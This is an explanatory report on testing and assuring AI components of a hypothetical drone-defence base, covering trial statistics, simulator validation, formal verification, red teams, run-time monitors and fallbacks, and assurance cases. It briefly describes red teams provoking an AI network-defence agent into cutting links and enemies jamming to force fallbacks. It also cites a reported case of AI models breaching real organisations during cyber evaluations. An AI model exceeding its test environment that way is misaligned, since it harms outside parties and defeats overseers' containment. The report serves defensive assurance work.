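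A trial also counts as evidence about a failure only if that failure could have happened in it. If every aircraft in the trials is an attack drone, the base cannot shoot down a friendly one, so even 2,995 trials without a failure are no evidence that it avoids unintended engagements. To test that, the trials have to include friendly drones, some of them returning without a radio link, and any civilian aircraft that might pass.

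#### What independence requires

Independence means that the result of one trial does not change the chance of failure in another. Ten flights on the same afternoon share the same light, wind, drone and crew, so a problem with the low sun may affect all ten. If trials come in batches of m, and results within a batch have correlation ρ, then n trials are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten flights a day and a correlation of 0.1, the 2,995 trials are worth about 1,580, and the team would need about 5,700. Repeating a simulation with the same random numbers is worse, because it gives the same result each time and adds nothing to the count.

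The trials also have to represent the engagements that the claim covers. If only 60 of the 3,000 trials, or 2 per cent, take place in fog and none fails, they show only that the failure rate in fog is below about 4.9 per cent. An enemy who knows this will attack in fog. A claim about each important condition therefore needs its own set of trials, which multiplies the total number required.

#### Why retraining may void the count

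Running 2,995 trials at ten a day takes 300 days. Engineers retrain the base's models every few months, so they would replace the models before the team had finished testing them. Retraining can change every parameter, so the completed trials are evidence only about the models that were tested.

The team can reuse some of the earlier work. Results for the launcher's handwritten rules remain valid if the rules and their inputs have not changed. The team can also run the new model on recordings from the old trials, provided the engineers did not train it on them. Where the new model gives the same labels as the old one, much of the old evidence probably still applies. Where a label differs, the recording is a poor substitute for a new trial, because the base would have pointed its camera somewhere else and the recording does not show what it would have seen.

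Code isolation lets engineers do a light retest after changing something non-critical, such as the colour of a menu, but not after changing the labelling models, because the launcher acts on the tracks those models supply.

#### Borrowing evidence from earlier tests

Bayesian statistics, which the Department also recommends, lets a team combine new trials with earlier knowledge. In the simplest version, an assessor might count a simulation campaign as 1,000 live trials without a failure. The team would then need to run only 1,995 live trials. But the figure of 1,000 is a judgement, and if the simulator leaves out the lost-link flight, its results may provide no evidence about that hazard. An assessor should check how the conclusion changes when the figure is 1,000, 100 and zero.

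### Choosing among a million combinations

Ten conditions, such as visibility and wind, with four levels each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At ten trials a day, testing each combination once would take about 287 years. The Department of Defense estimates that the possible conditions and scenarios for a real system could easily number in the billions or trillions.

Pairwise testing covers every combination of settings for any two conditions. If visibility and wind each have four settings, they have 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. Ten conditions with four settings each form 45 pairs, so there are 45 × 16 = 720 combinations to cover. Each trial covers 45 of them, one for each pair, and a computer program can usually find a set of about 30 trials that covers all 720.

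The argument for testing small combinations of conditions comes from faults in ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found that one or two conditions were enough to trigger 70 to 97 per cent of failures in four kinds of software. Learned components may not follow this pattern, since a model's output can depend on many inputs at once.

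Pairwise testing misses many failures that need three or more conditions. There are 7,680 combinations of three conditions and their levels, and 30 trials can cover at most 3,600 of them. The same trials cover fewer than one in eight of the combinations of four conditions. A pairwise plan would probably have missed the cut-link case, which needed four conditions: a burst of traffic, a friendly drone in the air, a low and fast return, and an expired friendly mark.

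The method can also miss failures that occur only some of the time. In 30 trials, each pair of levels appears about twice on average. If the base fails one time in ten when those two levels coincide, there is an 81 per cent chance that both trials will succeed. The trials also cannot reveal a problem that occurs only at an untested level, such as visibility of 3 kilometres when the four tested levels are 2, 5, 10 and 20 kilometres.

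#### Searching for the edge of failure

An adaptive search uses the results so far to choose the next trial. Suppose the base succeeds at 4 kilometres of visibility and fails at 2.

1. The search tries 3 kilometres, and the base succeeds. The edge lies between 2 and 3.
2. It tries 2.5 kilometres, and the base fails. The edge lies between 2.5 and 3.
3. After three more trials, it has narrowed the edge to about 60 metres.

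If the edge is near 2.6 kilometres, the team has learned from five trials that the base's operating limit of 2 kilometres is wrong. Results near the edge vary by chance, so a real search would have to repeat each trial several times.

With ten conditions, the search needs a score that shows how close a trial came to failure. At the base, the score could be the number of seconds between the launch and when the drone would have crossed the 800-metre line. Software fits a simple model to the scores, predicts where they will fall fastest, and runs more simulations there. Other tools look for outliers, such as a simulated attack in which the base took much longer than in similar attacks.

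Such a search may miss a failure that gives no warning. In the cut-link case, the friendly mark protects Drone 1 and every score looks normal until the mark expires ten seconds after the cut. Failure path testing is better suited to finding this kind of failure. The base has nine links to posts, surveillance drones and the operator's console. Cutting each link, and each pair of links, at every second of a one-minute engagement takes (9 + 36) × 60 = 2,700 simulations. These could reveal the cut-link case if the simulator includes the expiring mark and the drone's flight home.

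An adaptive search also cannot provide a failure rate. If 40 of 500 simulations fail, the 8 per cent mostly reflects how strongly the search favoured conditions likely to cause failure. To estimate a rate, the team needs a separate random sample, drawn in proportion to how often the conditions occur. Automatic domain randomisation, another of the Department's methods, varies the weather, terrain and sensor noise at random and can supply such a sample. The estimate will be accurate only if the engineers choose realistic ranges and frequencies for those conditions.

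### Measuring the gap between simulation and reality

The value of simulated tests depends on how well the simulator predicts real results. To validate a simulator, a team runs the same test in the simulator and in the field, then compares the results. The Department of Defense advises comparing the spread of the results as well as their average. The simple example below shows why, using the distances at which a post first detects an attack drone.

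| Illustrative result | Average | Standard deviation | Share detected closer than 1,400 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 1,910 m | 90 m | less than 1 in 100 million |
| 40 live flights | 1,900 m | 250 m | about 1 in 44 |

The simulator and the live flights give almost the same average detection distance, but they differ in how often a drone is detected too late. A drone detected at 1,400 metres reaches the 800-metre line in 15 seconds, and the base needs all 15 to produce a track, so the operator has no time to decide. If the distances follow a bell curve, this would happen in about 2 per cent of attacks based on the live flights, but almost never based on the simulator.

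One common measure of the gap compares, for every distance d, the share of detections closer than d:

D = max |F_sim(d) − F_live(d)|,

where F_sim and F_live are those shares. Here D is about 0.24. If the simulator were right, a sample of 40 flights would produce a D above 0.21 only about one time in twenty, so the team has good reason to reject the simulator for this use. The measure is not very sensitive to rare events, however, and 40 flights would include only about one late detection. The team should therefore fly extra trials in the conditions that it expects to cause late ones.

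The comparison is more convincing if the team writes down the simulator's predictions before the flights. Engineers who see the live results first can adjust the simulator until it matches them, and it may then fit only those 40 flights. They should set some flights aside for a final check.

A simulator may also be good enough for one purpose but not another. One that predicts detection distances well may still model radio links unrealistically, with messages failing at random rather than in long runs as they do on real links. To check the simulated images used to test the camera model, the team can film a real flight, recreate it in the simulator with the same path and light, and compare the model's scores on both sets of images. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that training on simulated dusk did not help with real night images, which is a reason to repeat this comparison for each kind of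 weather.

Speed can also limit testing. The Department notes that some decision software runs properly only in real time, so 100,000 one-minute engagements would take 69 days on one computer. Engineers could replace the software with a faster approximation, but they would then be testing the approximation instead of the software itself. The Department prefers to run the actual software in a simulator that the government owns, so that the developer does not control the test. Suppliers may refuse to hand over the software unless the contract requires it.

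### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a design has a stated property for every input in a stated set, whereas a trial checks only a sample of inputs. For a neural network, the property might be that the correct label scores higher than every other label.

A very small network illustrates the method. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two internal units:

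h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The margin between the correct label and its rival is m = 1 − h₁ − h₂, and the engineers want to prove that m is positive whenever both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6. In that range, h₁ and h₂ are each at most 0.2, so m is at least 0.6. These few subtractions prove the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

If the inputs range from 0.1 to 0.9, each unit can reach 0.8, and the same method shows only that m is at least −0.6, which is not enough to tell whether the property holds. The method does not account for the fact that the units cannot both reach 0.8 at once. A verifier then splits the problem according to which units are above zero. If both are, their sum is 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 0.8. The sum is also at most 0.8 in the other three cases, so m is at least 0.2 and the property holds.

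Larger networks are generally harder to verify because each unit that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 internal units, giving up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, so the tool had to avoid examining most of them. Newer tools can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, but usually only for very small changes to each image. Difficulty also depends on the network's structure and the size of the input set, so a parameter count alone does not show whether a proof is feasible.

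Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a contest with eight teams and 25 benchmarks, run on hardware of equal cost. The teams had to choose their settings before they saw the final test sets. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), the purpose of the following year's contest was to compare the tools' speed and the size of problem they can handle. A good result is therefore evidence about a tool, but does not show that the networks it verified would work on a battlefield.

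#### Why a proof near known images is not enough

Most proofs about image models concern small changes to a known image. A tool might prove that the camera model keeps the label "bird" when every pixel changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. Such a proof is exact if the tool is correct but, like randomised smoothing, it doesn't show that the label is right.

The proof also doesn't cover nearly all the images that the camera will record. When a drone moves by one pixel, the pixels along its edge change from bright sky to dark wing, which could be a change of 150 steps, or 75 times the allowance. An image of a new drone at dusk will lie outside the proven region around every image in the collection. Adding more images doesn't fill the space between them, and nobody can write a mathematical description of "every image of an attack drone" for a tool to check.

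Proofs are more useful where the inputs have a clear meaning. Engineers could prove that the launcher never fires within ten degrees of the barracks, or that the base computer never recommends firing at a track with a current friendly mark. They could also verify a small network that takes speed, height and heading as inputs. These proofs assume that the inputs are correct, so they would not protect against a false friendly mark.

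When engineers retrain a small network, they can rerun the proof tool overnight instead of repeating 2,995 trials. As with other tests, they have to run it on the compressed version that will go into service.

### Adversarial test teams

Random trials are unlikely to reproduce an attack planned for weeks, so the base also needs a red team like the one in DARPA's SABER programme. The Department of Defense uses such teams partly because they can test components whose inner workings nobody understands, since an attacker needs only to find an input that works.

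Under the base's threat model, the team would get twenty decoys, six weeks and a copy of the post model. Its members should not work for the supplier, and they should be free to combine methods, because a team restricted to images would miss attacks such as provoking the network-defence agent into cutting a drone's link. The assumptions in the assurance case are a good place to start.

After engineers repair a weakness, the team should repeat the original attack and also try to get around the repair. If the repair identifies a decoy by its colour, for example, repainting the decoy may be enough to defeat it. Repeated attacks also wear out equipment, so the programme may need spare drones and posts.

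A successful attack shows that a weakness exists but not how often an enemy would use it. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the team may have lacked skill or time. Engineers can roughly gauge the team's skill by secretly planting weaknesses. Suppose they plant ten, and the team finds seven of them along with fourteen that nobody knew about. If the unknown weaknesses are about as hard to find as the planted ones, there were probably about 14 / 0.7 = 20 unknown weaknesses, of which about six remain. The estimate will be too low if the planted ones were easier to find. The engineers also have to remove all ten planted weaknesses before the base goes into service.

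The Department warns that a test team's assumptions about the enemy may be wrong. American testers may attack the base in ways that suit American equipment and training, while a real enemy may prefer cheaper methods or accept heavier losses. Intelligence about recent attacks can help correct these assumptions, as can a second team that has not seen the first team's plan.

#### Isolating the test range

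Tests of cyber-attack and cyber-defence can cause damage outside the test range. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its AI models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Testers should therefore check directly that a range is isolated instead of trusting its settings.

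At the base, engineers could physically disconnect the range from outside networks and give every device credentials that work nowhere else. Before each run, someone would try to reach an outside address from inside the range, including through maintenance connections and the drones' radios. A separate monitor that the system under test cannot alter would stop the run if any traffic got out. The launcher also needs safeguards that still work if the software fails, such as inert interceptors and a mechanical limit on where it can point.

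Isolation makes the test less realistic because the base will depend on outside networks once it is fielded. Testers can simulate those networks inside the range, but they then have another simulation to validate.

### Testing policy and the people who carry it out

Good methods have little effect if policy does not require them or if too few people can apply them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has examined both problems.

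GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Department's policies with the practices of leading companies, which test in short, repeated cycles. The policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but those for the main acquisition routes, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not. According to Breaking Defense's *To field weapons quicker, Pentagon should improve testing and evaluation process* (2025), the Department and the services agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The office of the Secretary only partly agreed with the three addressed to it, which included revising its policies to fully reflect the leading practices.

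GAO's comparison focuses mainly on delivering weapons faster, and it supports testing earlier and more often. It is less useful for deciding how much testing is enough against an enemy, because most commercial companies do not face one.

Staffing may be the more immediate problem. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) found that the 2025 reorganisation of the office that oversees operational testing streamlined some processes, but that large staff cuts left the office with more work than it could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. An assessor who learns that the office reviewed a test plan should therefore ask who read it, how long they had, and whether they knew enough about learned components to find a mistake.

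## Monitoring the system in use and updating it

Tests before fielding cover only some conditions, so an assessor also needs to know how the system will behave in untested ones. A run-time monitor checks the system during use and can trigger a fallback, a simpler behaviour that does not depend on the learned component.

### Run-time assurance step by step

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains how engineers build a run time assurance scheme.

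1. A learned controller that nobody has fully verified proposes a command, such as "continue north at full speed".
2. A monitor predicts where the drone would be a moment later if it obeyed.
3. A switching rule checks whether the fallback could still keep the drone safe from there. If so, the command goes through.
4. If not, the fallback takes over. It is a simple controller, such as one that only brakes, and engineers have verified it.

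The rule has to account for what will happen next as well as the system's current state. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but it cannot brake in time.

Aircraft already use versions of this. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a second one, based on the older 747's control laws, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design. American F-16s carry a system that takes over from the pilot when it predicts a crash. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

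Engineers can verify the monitor, the rule and the fallback without understanding the learned controller, and they do not have to verify them again when they change the controller. Hobbs and colleagues warn, however, that engineers using this scheme still need some confidence in the learned controller.

### Fifty metres from a boundary

Suppose a surveillance drone must not cross the northern edge of its permitted area. It flies straight at the edge at speed v, can brake at a, and takes a time τ to react. The fallback has to start at a distance of

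d = vτ + v² / (2a).

A drone flying at 20 metres a second that brakes at 5 m/s² after a half-second delay needs 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop. If the monitor triggers braking 49 metres from the edge, the drone crosses it by a metre. The stopping distance depends heavily on speed. At 5 metres a second, the drone could safely fly to 5 metres from the edge before braking.

The formula assumes perfect knowledge of the drone. Small departures from that add up quickly.

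| Change (illustrative) | Fallback must start at |
|---|---|
| None | 50 m |
| The position may be 5 metres wrong | 55 m |
| The drone speeds up at 3 m/s² during the delay | 57 m |
| A tailwind cuts the braking to 4 m/s² | 60 m |
| The delay is 1 second | 60 m |
| All four together | 93 m |

The four changes add a total of 32 metres when each is made separately, but 43 metres when all are made together, because a longer delay gives the drone more time to speed up and the weaker brakes then have to slow it from a higher speed.

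The designers also have to decide when the learned controller gets control back. If it does so as soon as the drone is safe, it may fly straight at the edge again. A latched fallback keeps control until some further condition holds, such as a person's approval. Another remedy is to blend the commands instead of switching between them:

command = (1 − λ) × learned command + λ × fallback command, where λ = e^(−βh).

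Here h is the smallest margin that would remain if the fallback took over now, and β sets how early the fallback begins to intervene. With β at 0.1 per metre, the fallback has 14 per cent of the control when h is 20 metres, 61 per cent at 5 metres and all of it at zero.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested blending on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to try out flight software. A jet cannot stop, so its fallback was a level 180-degree turn. At 200 metres a second and a bank of 60 degrees, such a turn has a radius of about 2.4 kilometres. During five flights in September 2024, a human pilot tried to break limits on height, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed within its height limits and out of the forbidden airspace. It exceeded its g-force limit by fractions of a g because the software used a simplified model of the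 aircraft's response. Singletary and colleagues still report success on all 14 test points, so an assessor should ask how a supplier defines success.

The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against a height limit, and the software intervened earlier than necessary near the floor. Singletary runs a company that develops this technology, and no AI flew the aircraft in these tests, so it would be valuable for an independent team to repeat the tests with a learned controller.

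### Machines with no harmless default

Braking works as a fallback because a hovering drone does little harm, but the launcher has no similarly safe fallback. Suppose five attack drones arrive together just as the visibility meter drops to 1.9 kilometres. The operating conditions lock saturation mode off, so the operator has to approve each shot. At 5 seconds per decision, she deals with three drones in the 15 seconds she has, and two get through. If the mode had stayed on, the launcher might have fired at a friendly drone that the models mislabelled in the haze.

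Once the monitor has tripped, nobody can trust the models' estimate of the chance that a track is an attacker. The commander therefore has to decide whether to hold fire using facts that the models do not supply, such as whether any friendly aircraft is in the air. Comparing harms does not settle the choice, because the comparison depends on that same chance. For example, if shooting down a friendly aircraft is four times as bad as letting an attacker through, holding fire is better when the chance is below 0.8.

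The network-defence agent has no harmless default either, since it can do damage by cutting a link or by leaving one up.

| Asset | Fallback | When it suits | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor post | Report a fault and stop labelling | Other posts cover the same ground | It leaves a gap in a valley that it watches alone |
| Surveillance drone | Hover | It has plenty of battery | It becomes an easy target |
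| Surveillance drone | Fly home on an agreed route | The launcher's software knows the route | An enemy drone may copy the route |
| Network-defence agent | Raise alerts but cut nothing | A person can respond quickly | Malware may spread before anyone responds |
| Network-defence agent | Cut everything except listed links | An intruder is spreading fast | It cuts off a friendly system that nobody listed |
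| Launcher | Hold fire | Friendly aircraft are in the air | An attack gets through |
| Launcher | Ask the operator about each shot | There are one to three tracks | It is too slow for a larger attack |
| Launcher | Fire by handwritten rules on speed, heading and distance | All friendly aircraft are on the ground | It hits a civilian aircraft that fits the rules |

Fallbacks can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary. If separate monitors handle the two dangers in order of severity, the aircraft may avoid the ground by crossing the boundary. One monitor that considers both dangers can choose a better manoeuvre but costs more to build. On the base, a jammed radio band could send both surveillance drones home and lock off saturation mode in the same second. The operator would then have to approve every shot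 without camera images. Testers therefore need to trigger the fallbacks together as well as one by one.

### False alarms and provoked fallbacks

A monitor can measure the distance to a boundary, but no instrument measures how close a correct label is to becoming wrong. Monitors for the base's models therefore have to rely on indirect signs, such as disagreement between sensors, low scores or a statistical shift in the readings, and they will sometimes be wrong.

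Suppose a monitor checks once a second and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so it raises about 0.86 false alarms a day, and ten such monitors raise almost nine. If a real fault occurs once a month, the crew sees about 260 false alarms for each real one.

People stop using a system that intervenes when it doesn't need to. When engineers were developing the F-16's crash-avoidance system, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They also asked pilots to dive at the ground and start the recovery when they felt they had to. They used the results to set the system to act later than an alert pilot would.

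Requiring three bad readings in a row would remove most random false alarms, but it adds a two-second delay, in which an attack drone flies 80 metres. It also does little to prevent false alarms with a lasting cause, such as a bank of fog. Another approach is to learn the switching rule. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that a learned rule consistently outperformed a hand-designed one in a detailed flight simulator, though only for fallbacks that never return control. However, this approach puts a learned component into the part of the system that engineers were supposed to be able to verify.

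An enemy can also cause a fallback deliberately. Suppose jamming turns saturation mode off and locks it off until five minutes after the jamming ends. An enemy who jams for 10 seconds in every 310 keeps the mode off continuously while transmitting 3 per cent of the time, which makes the jammer hard to find. Without the five-minute lock, the mode returns at once, but the enemy can then switch it on and off repeatedly until the operator no longer knows who is choosing the targets.

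Designers can require a second sign before the base switches to a fallback, or give the base several independent radio bands. They cannot prevent every false trigger, so the red team should trigger each fallback and then attack. The assurance case needs to include the base's performance in that state, since a capable enemy may keep it there.

### What DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme produced

DARPA set up its Assured Autonomy programme because existing assurance methods assume that a system stops learning once it enters service. The programme aimed for "continual assurance", in which engineers assure the system provisionally when they design it, then keep monitoring and re-evaluating it as the system and its surroundings change.

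Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, applied the monitor-and-fallback scheme to an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a neural network and a camera. They showed in simulation that several different monitors could keep the aircraft safe even when the network was defective. Taxiing suits the scheme unusually well because an aircraft on the ground can stop.

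The research institute SRI received $2.02 million under DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme and built TrinityAI, which is meant to improve resistance to attack and make decisions easier to interpret. Neither SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)* nor DARPA's own account of the programme gives failure rates or results from the field. DARPA points instead to a public collection of tools that an assessor can use, but a supplier that cites the programme still has to show that its own monitors work.

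### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The best public flight evidence comes from a different DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes how developers loaded learned controllers into the X-62A in December 2022 and flew it several times over a few days. The aircraft had made 21 test flights by September 2023, including mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that officials would not say how often the AI won, but said the purpose was to show that such software could be tested safely.

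Two layers of protection made this possible. The aircraft's older software monitors more than 200 limits. According to The Air Current, when the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental AI controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot on board. The pilot can also disconnect the controller at any time. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), an Air Force article, states that no pilot had to do so during the dogfights.

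That record is encouraging but short. Even if the claim covered all 21 flights, the true intervention rate could be as high as 13 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The claim also leaves out automatic trips, and the Air Force has not published a count of those.

The flights provide stronger evidence about updating software. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over the 21 flights, and Breaking Defense reported that engineers could revise an algorithm and fly it again within hours. The team could work this fast because it did not change the safety trips.

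In the latest tests, in April 2026, an AI agent flying the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to fly 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Lockheed Martin, which built the agent, does not say how many intercepts the agent attempted. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* notes that earlier tests mostly relied on simulated sensor data and that a safety pilot still flies on every test. In parallel tests, the Air Force put another company's agent on the X-62A and tried stricter rules to keep it within limits set by its users, but Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* gives no results for those rules.

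The safety trips protect the X-62A from bad flying but do not protect it from choosing the wrong target. Everyone on the range knew that the T-38 was the target, so the flights do not address the base's most serious hazard.

### Lost communications

Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Grand Challenges in Resilience*, distinguish resilience by design (building a system to withstand stated disturbances) from resilience by reaction (recovering quickly after a failure). They consider disturbances of three kinds, namely ordinary faults, attacks and unexpected inputs. They count a missed deadline as a failure even if nothing crashes, which is sensible for a base with 30 seconds to respond.

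A lost radio link calls for both kinds. Each monitor should run on the machine it protects, because a drone that has lost its link cannot receive a command to brake from another computer. The launcher's permission to use saturation mode could also expire unless the operator's console renews it every 5 seconds. If the link fails, a launcher that fires every 3 seconds can then take at most two more shots. A shorter permission period would allow fewer unsupervised shots, but the permission would lapse more often when the radio drops a few messages.

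The surveillance drone automatically flies home when it loses contact. The cut-link case showed that the route matters, so the drone should climb, slow down and follow a path already stored in the base computer.

### Logs, incident reports and recovery

After a fallback, engineers need to reconstruct what each part received and did. The F-16 system records data about every recovery. The base should record the model version, its scores, the monitor's readings, the command the learned component proposed and the command the machine executed. The clocks have to be synchronized, because an error of one second could make a link appear to fail before the agent cut it.

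Sound recordings need little storage. A microphone that takes 16,000 two-byte samples a second produces 2.8 gigabytes a day, so a month of sound from six posts fits in about 500 gigabytes. Camera images take more space, so the base could keep only the minutes before and after an event. It should also keep some ordinary periods chosen at random, because a log of alarms contains none of the failures that the monitors missed.

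The crew needs to know in advance what to report. The list might include unintended engagements, recommendations to fire at friendly aircraft, fallbacks without an obvious cause, and occasions when the operator could not stop the launcher in time. Near misses are worth collecting because they are more common than accidents. If one occurs in every 2,000 flights, a base that makes ten flights a day will see one about every 200 days, while ten such bases that share reports will see one about every 20 days.

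Reports also have to reach the people who rely on the information. In the Minab case, the analyst's note reportedly did not reach them. A report from one base should go to every unit that uses the same model, and someone should have the authority to switch off a mode everywhere while engineers investigate.

Engineers recovering a captured post copy its logs first, because wiping the post would also erase the evidence of how the enemy got in. They then reinstall a known version, restore any no-fire zones set since the last backup, and give the post new credentials. During the post's first day back, the base could use its detections to turn cameras but not to support a recommendation to fire. If the post's reports match those of its neighbours, the base returns it to full use.

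### Which evidence survives an update

To decide which evidence is still valid after retraining, the team should record what each piece depended on, such as the model's parameters, its compressed version, the processor, the thresholds or the display. After an update, the team compares that record with the list of changes. Evidence is still valid if nothing it depended on has changed. If something has changed, or if nobody can tell, the team repeats the test.

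Suppose engineers retrain the post model, partly to stop it mislabelling friendly drones that fly home without a link.

| Evidence | What it depends on | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The launcher cannot fire towards the barracks | Handwritten rule, launcher | Keep, after checking that the files are identical |
| The drone stops before a boundary | Speed, brakes, delay | Keep |
| Error rates of the post model | Its parameters | Repeat for every condition |
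| Speed and accuracy of the compressed model | Parameters, processor | Repeat on a real post |
| Calibration and prediction-set thresholds | The model's scores | Recalculate on new recordings |
| False-alarm rate of a monitor that uses scores | The model's scores | Repeat |
| Errors shared with the camera model | Both models | Repeat |
| Red-team results | Parameters, scene | Repeat the successful attacks and try new ones |
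| The operator's ability to catch errors | Display, kinds of error | Repeat a short exercise with the new model's mistakes |

The team then runs the old and new models on 10,000 recordings that neither has trained on. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Recordings | Number | Old model's errors | New model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly drones returning without a link | 200 | 80 | 8 |
| Fixed-wing attack drones | 300 | 6 | 24 |
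| Everything else | 9,500 | 114 | 118 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 150 |

The new model makes a quarter fewer errors overall and nearly fixes the problem it was meant to fix, but it misses four times as many fixed-wing attack drones as the old model. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose the two models disagree on 20 recordings of these drones and the new one is wrong on 19. If the recordings were independent and each model were equally likely to be the wrong one, a result that bad would occur about once in 50,000 comparisons.

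The team should not install this version, because the base has no other safeguard against a fixed-wing attacker that the posts fail to label. A returning drone already has another safeguard, since the computer now keeps it on record as "friendly, contact lost". The engineers add more fixed-wing recordings and train again, and the next version makes 10 errors on returning drones and 7 on fixed-wing attackers. They check it on fresh recordings, because the first set guided the changes.

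If the new version passes, it first runs on two posts for two weeks, during which the base records its labels but does not use them. The team reviews every case that the old and new models label differently, and flies live trials of those cases. It keeps the old model and its matching thresholds on each post so that the crew can switch back to them within minutes.

Keeping the old model has risks too. If the enemy starts flying a drone that the old model misses half the time, waiting two weeks to replace it could get people killed. The base then needs an urgent route in which the team repeats the error counts and the tests on a real post, installs the update with saturation mode locked off, and postpones the remaining tests. Permission to use the update should expire after a week, so that the team has to finish the postponed tests or return to the old model.

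## Deciding whether the system may be used

The team at the base now has error rates, proofs, red-team reports and records of operators' exercises. A senior official must use this evidence to decide whether the base may use the system, in which modes and for how long. The official needs an argument that connects the evidence to the decision. The rules that govern the decision cover only some of the base's assets.

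### Building an assurance case

A claim in an assurance case should be a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the base fires at a friendly surveillance drone on fewer than 1 flight in 1,000". The context defines what the claim covers, including the operating conditions, the threat model and the version of every model. The argument gives the reasons why the main claim must be true if certain narrower claims are, and the evidence supports those narrower claims. The case should also list the remaining doubts, because the official who approves the system accepts them too.

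Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, some of whom work in the US Defense Department's chief AI office, proposed a common procedure for the department in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025). Every system gets the same top-level claim, that within its defined scope it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. The assurance work then has three phases.

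1. To prepare, developers describe the mission, the system and its foreseeable misuse. They break the top-level claim into narrower ones and agree what evidence each needs and who will review it.
2. To establish assurance, they assess the system, repair what they find and assess it again, until the reviewers accept the top-level case.
3. To maintain it, they monitor the system, control its versions, and reassess it at intervals and after major changes.

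The main advantage of a shared case is that one argument draws on evidence that separate offices usually keep apart. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot whose security testers look only for ordinary software vulnerabilities and whose safety board checks only its mechanical parts. Both approve it, and nobody asks whether a misleading sensor input could make it move dangerously. The cut-link case went unnoticed for a similar reason. A shared case can also save time because developers don't have to repeat a test for each office.

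The framework sets no pass mark. Developers set the criteria that others use to express their confidence, and a system counts as "assured" once the relevant people have enough confidence and accept the case. By that definition, a dangerous system could count as assured if its reviewers were too trusting. Kapusta and colleagues also acknowledge that the process needs more detail before programmes can apply it.

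An assurance case is useful only if somebody seriously tries to find out whether it is wrong. The Royal Air Force suffered from a poor one in September 2006, when one of its Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Contractors had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found it full of errors, and concluded that most of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

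### AMLAS for the learned components

Kapusta and colleagues leave the choice of methods to the developer. One established method for learned components is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. It has six stages, each with a template argument for the developer to complete. The last column shows how the base might apply AMLAS, with illustrative numbers.

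| Stage | Question | The model in the sensor posts |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Which hazards could this model contribute to? | Labelling a friendly drone as an attacker; missing an attack drone |
| Requirements | What must it do, in measurable terms? | Mislabel no more than 5% of friendly drones returning without a link |
| Data | Are the recordings relevant, complete, accurate and balanced? | Returns from every direction, at dusk and in rain |
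| Learning | Why this kind of model and these settings? | It fits on the post's processor; the team logs the versions it rejected |
| Verification | Does it meet the requirements on data its developers did not use? | A separate team records 200 new returns |
| Deployment | Does it still meet them inside the whole system? | Tests on a real post, with its monitor and fallback |

The second stage would have exposed the old post model's high error rate on lost-link returns. But AMLAS starts from the system's hazards, so a team that never thought of a lost-link return would not write a requirement for it. A hazard analysis such as STPA therefore needs to come before AMLAS.

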